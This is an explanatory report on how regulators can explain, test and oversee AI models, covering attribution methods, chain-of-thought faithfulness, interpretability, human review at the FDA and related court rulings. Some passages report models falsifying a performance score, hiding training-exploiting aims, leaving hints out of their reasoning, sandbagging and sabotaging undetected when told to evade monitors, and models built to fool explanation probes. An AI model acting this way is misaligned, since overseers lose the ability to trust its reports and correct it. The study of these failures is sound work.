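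Operators can also manipulate these methods, as Krishna and colleagues note. LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered inputs, some unlike any real application. A dishonest company could build a model that detects these artificial inputs and produces fair decisions for them, while discriminating against real applicants. The explanation would then accurately describe how the model handles the artificial inputs but would not reveal the discrimination.

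### What no attribution method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of these failures come from the mathematics of the methods. Their results cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the whole difference in output, and linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of its explanations of each. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves.

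Suppose two models use only the number of employees, and both give 41% to a firm with 12 employees and 10% to a firm with 50. An explanation of either model would attribute the whole 31-point difference to size, because size is the only input. But suppose also that hiring a thirteenth employee would lower the smaller firm's score in one model and raise it in the other. Because the explanations are identical, the firm couldn't tell from them which effect hiring would have.

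The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not how often they do in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once people specify exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can answer the question better than many complex methods. One extra run, for example, would answer the waste firm's question about its late reports.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which is that when some inputs usually occur together, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every input in order) at once. Suppose firms that have had fires almost always have large insurance claims too. An agency trains its model twice, and one version relies on the fires while the other relies on the claims, with the same accuracy. A complete and faithful ranking would put a different input first for each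 version, so it wouldn't be stable. The paper shows that averaging over many trained models is the best available compromise of one kind, though the result is less faithful to any one of them.

This matters more to someone who takes the ranking as evidence about what makes waste sites dangerous than to a regulator that has locked a single version. The regulator needs to know why that version refused the firm, and can accept that another version might have refused it for a different reason.

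### When a language model states its own reasons

Language models can explain themselves in plain English, which makes their explanations easier to read and probably easier to believe. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps before the final answer. The chain of thought may leave out something the model used, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its output.

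In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, reveals what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to particular answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average, so detail was not a sign of completeness. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

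A regulator could easily meet the same problem. Suppose an application includes a remark that the firm's own consultant considers the site low-risk. A model reviewing the application might rate the site low-risk because of that remark, then write three pages about drainage and fire doors without mentioning the consultant. An official who checked every sentence about the drainage would find no errors and would not learn that the remark had influenced the rating.

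Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. So the low figures from 2025 don't apply to all reasoning models. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that keeps only the final answer may be discarding the more informative text.

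These percentages are approximate, because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found mismatches on ordinary prompts too. For instance, a model sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer differently. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

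Regulators also cannot assume that newer models will be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, states that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", and The Stack quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease". Monitorability is roughly how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

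Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, so it doesn't show that Astra would hide its reasons from an official who asked it to summarise letters. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that OpenAI has found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Still, the findings show that a model's chain of thought can become a poorer guide to how it reached its output even as the developer improves the model in other respects. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

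Design choices could widen the gap between a model's explanation and how it reached its output. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times and so can do more of their computation before writing anything. The safety experts it quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping that reasoning readable.

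### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers look inside a model instead of asking it to explain itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines several of Anthropic's models with a method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers ran a thousand prompts through a model and calculated, for each word in its vocabulary, which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word immediately or later. When such a pattern is active, a researcher can identify the word even if the model never writes it.

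The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activates the model's pattern for "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped that pattern for the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This result is better evidence than a saliency map because it shows the pattern helped cause the answer. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

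The method can also reveal what a model's text conceals, including behavior an inspector would want to know about. In one experiment, a model had learned to exploit biases in its training while hiding that aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal activity even on unrelated questions, but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score by editing a file, and the word "manipulation" appeared in its internal activity as it typed the false figures.

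Explaining why a model recommended refusing a licence is much harder, partly because these word patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the most active patterns were removed, the model did badly at multi-step reasoning and summarising, but could still classify text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. The patterns might therefore reveal little about how a model sorts applications into "grant" and "refuse".

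A word can also be active inside a model without affecting the output. When a model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared internally whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, but when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor who saw "fire" inside the model would need to make a similar swap to find out whether that word affected the recommendation.

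Even then, the lens gives a list of words without the connections between them. Suppose it showed "fire", "previous" and "owner" while a model read the waste firm's application. The model might have discounted the fire because it happened under the previous owner, or it might have registered the change of owner and still counted the fire against the new firm. The firm needs to know which happened, but the list would be the same in both cases. The lens also has a weakness with numbers, which matters because many regulatory decisions depend on whether a figure is above a limit. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked least well for the number words.

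Other methods fill some of these gaps. Attribution graphs come closest to explaining a single decision because they trace which internal features led to a particular output. Natural-language autoencoders describe internal activity in whole sentences, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that these descriptions can include claims with no basis in what the model is doing. They consider their own method useful for flagging suspicious behaviour but insufficient for monitoring, partly because a model might misbehave through a well-practised routine that bypasses the word patterns.

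All these methods need access to the model's internals, which an agency usually lacks when it rents a language model from a supplier. It could, however, run the Jacobian lens on an openly available model, since Anthropic has published the code.

### Uses that can tolerate mistakes

An explanation that is often wrong can still be useful if someone checks what it points to. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 firms a year, and clerks have entered a wrong fact in 50 of the files. An attribution tool flags a suspicious entry in 125 files, and 30 of those entries are wrong. The tool misses 20 errors and raises 95 false alarms, but staff who checked 125 files at random would find only about six errors. Staff can check each flagged entry against the original documents, so they don't have to trust the explanation.

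When an agency tells a firm why its application was refused, however, the explanation needs to be right in that firm's case, and being right on average isn't enough. If the same kind of tool names the wrong main reason in 5% of cases, 50 of the 1,000 firms get a false reason, and neither they nor the agency know which firms those are. One of them might drop an appeal that it would have won. Even a perfect account of how the model arrived at 41% wouldn't be the justification that Müller thinks people in this position are asking for.

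Monitoring a model for misconduct is an intermediate case. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can be informative even if it doesn't match the model's computation, because misconduct often leaves traces in it. A monitor that catches half of all misconduct is useful if its misses are random, but much less useful if the model can choose what to leave out of its chain of thought. The results on Astra therefore matter, even though they come from artificial tests.

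### Checking an explanation before relying on it

The best evidence for an explanation method is its record on cases where the true reason is known. Researchers already create such cases by planting a hint in a question or training a model to have a hidden aim. An agency could train a copy of its licensing model to penalise firms with a certain postcode, then check whether the method's explanations mention the postcode. By the 3/*n* rule, a method that found the planted reason in all of 300 independent cases would probably miss fewer than 1 in 100. That figure would hold only for similar models and reasons, so the agency should plant the kinds of fault it fears.

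An agency can also check the explanation in each case by rerunning the model without the fact given as the reason. Without the fire, the waste firm's score is 16%, which is below the limit of 30%, so a refusal letter that cites the fire correctly identifies what made the difference. A letter that cited the firm's small size would fail the check, because the score is still 34% when that fact is removed. With a language model, the agency would have to remove the passage about the fire and run both versions perhaps 20 times each, since the answer can vary between runs.

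This check shows which facts the output depended on but not how the model used them. For a firm deciding whether to appeal, those facts are probably enough. But the altered application has to be realistic. Deleting any mention of a fire while leaving the insurance claim it caused produces a file no real firm would submit, and the model may respond to it oddly.

The agency should also try removing several reasons at once. Suppose another firm has had both a fire and a chemical spill, and either alone would put it over 30%. Removing only the fire from its file leaves the refusal in place, and so does removing only the spill. If the agency removed just one fact at a time, it would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

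## Whether human reviewers catch wrong outputs

Tests and explanations miss some wrong outputs, and most agencies respond by promising that a person will make the decision. EMA expects a pathologist to review every AIM-NASH score, and the NRC and the FCA give similar assurances about their staff. The usefulness of this safeguard depends on how many wrong outputs the reviewer catches.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

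To catch a wrong output, a reviewer has to notice that it may be wrong, have the time and information to check it, and have the authority to reject it.

Wrong outputs are hard to notice when they look like right ones. The American patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) asked 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or risk in healthcare, whether they had come across in the past year an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading. 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% weren't sure.

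How long a check takes depends on the kind of mistake. A reviewer can find out in a minute or two that a cited study doesn't exist. She has to read a real study to discover that a summary misreports it. She may have to read the whole file to discover that the summary leaves out a side effect, even though the model was supposed to save her that work.

Reviewers may be unable to overrule a model in practice even when the rules allow it. An official who needs her manager's approval to disagree with the model, or who has a backlog to clear, may let a doubtful output through. The disability examiners whose software blocked them from using a valid rule had even less choice.

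Reviewers can miss many wrong outputs even when each step of the review usually works. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers suspect a problem in 40 of the 50, have time to check 33 of those, and reject 30, because in the other three a manager prefers the model's answer. Each step works at least 80% of the time, but the reviewers catch only 60% of the wrong outputs, and 20 pass.

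If reviewers correct 30 of the 50 wrong outputs in a set of 1,000, the error rate falls from 5% to 2%. However, reviewers also reject outputs that were right. If they wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 19 errors, for a total of 39. If they wrongly change slightly more than 3%, the agency has as many errors as it would without review.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA gave all its staff access to Elsa, a language model that reads, writes and summarises, on 2 June 2025. The agency said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose sites to inspect. In the announcement, it mentioned a successful pilot but gave no accuracy figures. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said a reviewer had told him that a job that had taken two to three days now took six minutes.

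Two days later, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported anonymous accounts from several officials. Two of them had asked Elsa who ran the agency, and it had named a former commissioner. A reviewer had a better experience, uploading test reports, asking Elsa questions about them and finding "two minor mistakes" when checking the answers. Elsa displays a notice that users should verify its responses.

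Later that month, the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or invent content. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that he then limited the claim to cases where Elsa works from a library of documents and has to cite them. Otherwise, he said, it could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because a citation to a real document doesn't guarantee that the document supports the sentence. Walsh also relied on human review, saying that nothing was likely to leave the agency without "a lot of eyes" on it. He said about 6,000 people used Elsa each week. *US FDA's Elsa AI Platform Is Not Guiding Regulatory Decisions, Official Says* (Kelly, 2025) reports an official's statement that AI would play no part in drug approvals.

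In July, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three said Elsa helped with tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. One employee told CNN, "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs (2025) reports that Elsa couldn't open many of the documents reviewers need, and that Makary said staff didn't have to use AI. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Walsh acknowledged the problem of invented content.

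The good and bad accounts can both be true. A reviewer who asks about a report she has just uploaded has given the model the right material and can check the answer against it. If she asks about the wider literature, the model may fill a gap by citing a study that nobody conducted.

We can learn little about the current Elsa from either kind of report, because the FDA later replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes the change and the versions that followed.

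On 16 April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee, "We now have over 90% of reviewers at FDA using AI." The quotation comes from a live blog of the hearing that includes Etzel's *RFK Jr. highlights peptides reform* (2026). Wide use doesn't show that a tool is accurate, and Kennedy didn't say how often reviewers used AI or for what.

Version 4.0 followed on 6 May. The FDA had merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO and had begun connecting Elsa to it, so staff would no longer have to upload documents themselves. Elsa could now also draft documents, analyse figures, search the web through a secure feature and run custom agents. The agency said its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation."

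Nobody can verify how a large language model arrives at a sentence, although staff can check code that it writes to calculate a figure. Verifying the inputs may also become harder. A reviewer who uploads five reports knows which ones the answer should draw on, but when Elsa searches the agency's files instead, the reviewer may not know that it has missed a relevant report.

*FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, said it was still unclear how far Elsa might invent citations or misrepresent findings. FDA officials had told a conference that the agency kept a "human in the lead" and that AI was making no regulatory decisions, but they would not rule out that it might in future.

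By July, Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work and that the agency still wasn't open enough about how its reviewers use AI. She didn't believe reviewers used Elsa for final decisions.

The FDA has also lost many of the people who would check model outputs. Its drug centre ended the 2025 fiscal year with 1,093 fewer employees and its biologics centre with 224 fewer (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The agency later said it had lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). In November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 vacancies and no confirmed commissioner (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A policy expert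 told PharmaVoice that staff were overworked and that managers sometimes asked them to take on areas outside their expertise. Reviewers in that position have less time to check an output and are less likely to notice that it needs checking.

As of mid-November 2026, neither the FDA nor anyone else seems to have published an evaluation of Elsa's accuracy. The closest thing to a measurement is the two minor mistakes the reviewer found in an unknown number of answers from the first version. Officials made the claims about human verification, and anonymous staff reported the invented studies. Nobody outside the agency can tell how often Elsa is wrong or how often reviewers catch the errors.

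### What the AI never told Purolea

The FDA expects the companies it regulates to check AI output too. In October 2025 its inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. They found insects and filth in the building and learned that the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The company had also used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records.

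Purolea hadn't carried out process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA rejected that excuse in its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). It treated the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of an existing rule that makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

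Lawyers who spoke to BioSpace saw the letter as ordinary enforcement of manufacturing rules. One of them, James Boiani, said the cause was unusual because software had replaced the people who should have been exercising judgement.

The best-known demand in the FDA's letter to Purolea, that an authorised person clear any AI output, might not have prevented the company from missing the validation requirement. A reviewer who doesn't know that the law requires validation could read every document the AI agent wrote and find nothing wrong, because the missing step isn't in any of them. A checklist taken directly from the regulations would have worked better, and so might the qualified consultant the FDA told Purolea to hire if it resumes production. But Purolea had so many other problems that we can't tell from its case how often well-run companies miss such requirements.

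### What experiments on oversight have found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He compared their requirements with earlier research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't meet them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works and have the public review that evidence.

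Much of the research on human review concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The effect can be very large even among specialists. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%, even though they could check the suggestion against the image.

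Public officials may be no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no tendency to follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first two, which had 605 and 904 participants from the general public. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence".

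The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from minorities, with the help of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, training might have a similar effect, though perhaps only while people remember it. None of the three experiments shows that officials check advice well, since people who trust experts and algorithms equally may trust both too much.

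In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased model. It had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

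Reviewers can miss discrimination because it is a pattern across many cases, and they see one case at a time. Each of a licensing model's wrongful refusals may look reasonable on its own, even if most of them fall on small firms. Finding the pattern requires error rates, however carefully reviewers examine each case.

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, where a technical fault gave child-welfare screeners some wrong risk scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores the screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could form an opinion without the score. An official who reads only Elsa's summary of a file has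 no second source to check it against.

### Experiments with language models

Answers from language models come with reasons, which might help reviewers spot mistakes or might make the mistakes more convincing. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the errors lowered scores by 14 percentage points.

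The trial was small and had errors in half its cases, far more than a working agency would tolerate. If anything, reviewers should find it easier to stay alert when errors are that common. The doctors' training evidently didn't keep them from missing errors, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. People who had used it were also more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback didn't remove the pattern. The participants were members of the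 public with less at stake than a drug reviewer, but they also had an easier job, because each question contained everything they needed to answer it.

### When people and models do better together

Models can still help human reviewers. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images and two read the highest-risk ones, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read every image. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The radiologists still examined the images themselves, and the scores helped them focus on the women at highest risk.

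Language models can also help clinicians make diagnoses. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and an adapted version of ChatGPT. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians averaged 82% to 85% with this system and 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference from clinicians who used it wasn't statistically significant.

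Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

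Agencies have the most reason to buy a model when it outperforms their staff, but a reviewer who is usually less accurate than the model will often be wrong when she overrules it. She may still be worth having because she can catch mistakes that no expert would make, or because the law requires a person to answer for the decision, but the agency shouldn't assume that she makes its decisions more accurate.

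### How checking uses up the time saved

Makary's reviewer saved two to three days, but six minutes is only long enough to read about three pages carefully. If the job had needed two days of reading, the reviewer can't have checked the output against the sources in six minutes, but may have checked it afterwards and not counted that time.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand but five minutes with a model, including the time to give it instructions, and that 50 of the model's 1,000 outputs are wrong. Staff redo by hand every error they find, and they find more when they spend longer checking.

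| Checking time per output | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that pass | Hours saved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 917 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 40 | 823 |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 20 | 553 |
| 50 minutes | 45 | 5 | 38 |

The right choice depends on how well people do the task without a model. If staff working by hand get 20 in 1,000 wrong, a 20-minute check gives the same accuracy in less than half the time. If they get only five wrong, matching them takes up nearly all the time the model saves. An agency can't combine the hours in the second row with the "human verification" in the fourth, so a claim to offer both would be false.

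Hogan Lovells reports an official's claim that AI tools let the FDA process freedom-of-information requests about 85% more efficiently, but nobody can interpret that figure without the error rate. Athni warns that checking and correcting Elsa's output could even make reviews longer, particularly now that one retrieval error can spread through several stages of a review.

Athni also worries that reviewers who stop reading primary evidence will lose the ability to judge it. There is some evidence for this from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused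 the drop, but a loss of skill on that scale would matter to an agency that relies on its staff to notice when the model is wrong.

### Links to sources

The easiest way to help reviewers catch wrong outputs is to link each statement to its source, as Elsa does when it works from a document library. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sources and explanations on 308 people who answered questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. Links therefore seem more useful than explanations, provided that reviewers open them.

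But links only help staff check what the model wrote, so to find omissions they have to start from the sources. An official could pick 60 of the public's letters at random and look for each one's main point in the summary. If all 60 are there, the 3/*n* rule suggests that the summary probably omits the main point of fewer than 5% of the letters. This check takes perhaps two hours instead of several days. The sample will usually miss an objection that only one letter raises, though that letter might be the most important one.

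A second model could check the first, though it may share the first one's mistakes, just as an agency's model may share an applicant's.

### Planted errors

As a model improves, fewer wrong outputs will reach its human reviewers, but the reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. People are bad at finding things that are rarely there. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security services add pictures of imaginary weapons to X-ray images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert.

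Planted errors also let an agency estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose the agency secretly adds 40 outputs with known errors to the 1,000 under review. Reviewers find 30 real errors and 24 of the planted ones, or 60%. If real errors are equally hard to find, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 50 real errors and reviewers missed about 20. With only 40 planted errors the estimate is rough, because the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 75%, and reviewers could have missed between 10 and about 40 real errors.

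Planting errors in AI outputs to test reviewers works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. An agency that plants invented studies will learn how well its staff catch those, but little about how well they notice omissions. The agency must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the output.

### Forming a view first

A reviewer who reaches her own conclusion before seeing the model's can't adopt the model's without first considering the case herself. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so agency staff who are allowed to choose a design may not pick the most effective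 one.

Reviewers who resist an AI's wrong advice may also resist its good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between clinicians who saw the model's opinion first and those who gave their own first. However, their model was usually right, so clinicians had few bad suggestions to resist.

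Requiring reviewers to form an independent view takes more staff time than other remedies, because they must do most of the work by hand. It makes sense where a mistake could be very harmful. For other work, an agency could require it on a random tenth of cases, which would also help staff keep their skills.

### A trial an agency could run

Mintz reports that the FDA's device centre is considering repeated tests and sample reviews for generative AI devices. The FDA could check Elsa in the same way. For each kind of task, it would need to know how many outputs are wrong before review, how many of the wrong ones reviewers catch, how many correct ones they make worse, and how long all this takes.

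A randomised trial would show whether reviewers do better with the tool than without it. An agency could assign files at random to the two groups and count the errors that remain in the finished work. If the error rates were 2% and 5%, about 600 files in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were 2% and 3%, each group would need about 3,800 files for the same chance. With thousands of staff using Elsa every week, the FDA could probably collect that many for a routine task within months. Experts who didn't know which files had involved the tool would have to look for the errors from scratch, because the errors that matter most here are the ones the original reviewers missed.

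## What courts and the public accept

An agency that never runs such a trial may still have to defend its decisions in court. Judges ask whether the agency had the power to act, gave proper reasons, used a fair procedure and relied on lawful grounds. They rarely ask how accurate a model is or whether anyone can understand it. An opaque model could make any of these four requirements harder to meet, but most rulings so far have been about other faults, such as keeping methods secret, applying mistaken rules or failing to look at individual cases.

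### Reasons and methods in American law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how US federal agencies act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means arose after the federal road-safety agency dropped a requirement in 1981 for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency dropped it because most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The insurer State Farm challenged the change, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency must "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action".

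This rule requires the agency to give its reasons, which don't obviously include how a model computes its output. An agency might satisfy it by showing why it chose the model, how the model performed in tests and why the result supports the decision. This is roughly Coglianese and Lehr's defence. But courts accept only the reasons the agency had when it decided, not ones its lawyers think of later.

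Agencies must also disclose how the models behind their rules work. In 2005 the federal trucking agency kept a rule that let drivers spend 11 hours a day at the wheel, up from the traditional 10. It relied on a model of how tiredness affects crash risk, but gave the public no chance to comment on how the model worked. A federal appeals court struck down the 11-hour limit in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007) because the agency hadn't allowed that comment or explained important parts of the method. An outside statistician could have checked this model easily enough. The agency later explained the model and kept the 11-hour limit.

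Courts can also reject a model that doesn't suit the case. In 1994 the same court ruled against the EPA for applying a general air-pollution model to an industrial chemical whose behavior didn't match the model's assumptions. The challengers could identify the mismatch because the relevant assumption was written down. They would have to find such a mismatch in a neural network by testing it, since nobody writes down a neural network's assumptions.

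People who stand to lose something have also challenged secret models under the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure, with mixed results. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from the secret COMPAS program at sentencing, provided that the scores come with written warnings and don't determine the sentence. A year later a federal judge in Houston let teachers take their school district to trial over secret software that rated them by their pupils' test results, because they had no way to check their scores for mistakes. The district then settled the case.

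### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The most detailed American ruling on an agency's use of a language model is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided in May 2026. The NEH is a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The judge's reasoning about who is responsible for a model's output could also apply to regulators, although these decisions were about funding.

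According to McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, NEH staff had rated existing grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration opposed. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters, then copied the answers into the spreadsheets DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel.

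Fox didn't tell ChatGPT what "DEI" meant and was unsure how it understood the term. He and his colleague didn't read the grant applications. The letters went out in the name of the NEH's acting chairman. He hadn't known that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he thought some of its explanations made no sense. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no DEI component, but DOGE refused. 1,057 grants ended only because they had been labelled as DEI.

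Some of the labels were absurd. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because its planned exhibition would be "inclusive". It also flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It did not flag a project for veterans in West Texas, because that project "focuses on veterans". The two veterans' projects differed in other ways, but McMahon treated the pair as evidence that race had made the difference.

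The government argued that any such classification came from ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon rejected this, holding that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they "are the Government’s own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the test for the grants. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

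A model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer, but that did not matter in this case. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's label for a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans because the film was "focused on a singular race". Once an official adopts a reason, a court can judge it as the official's own.

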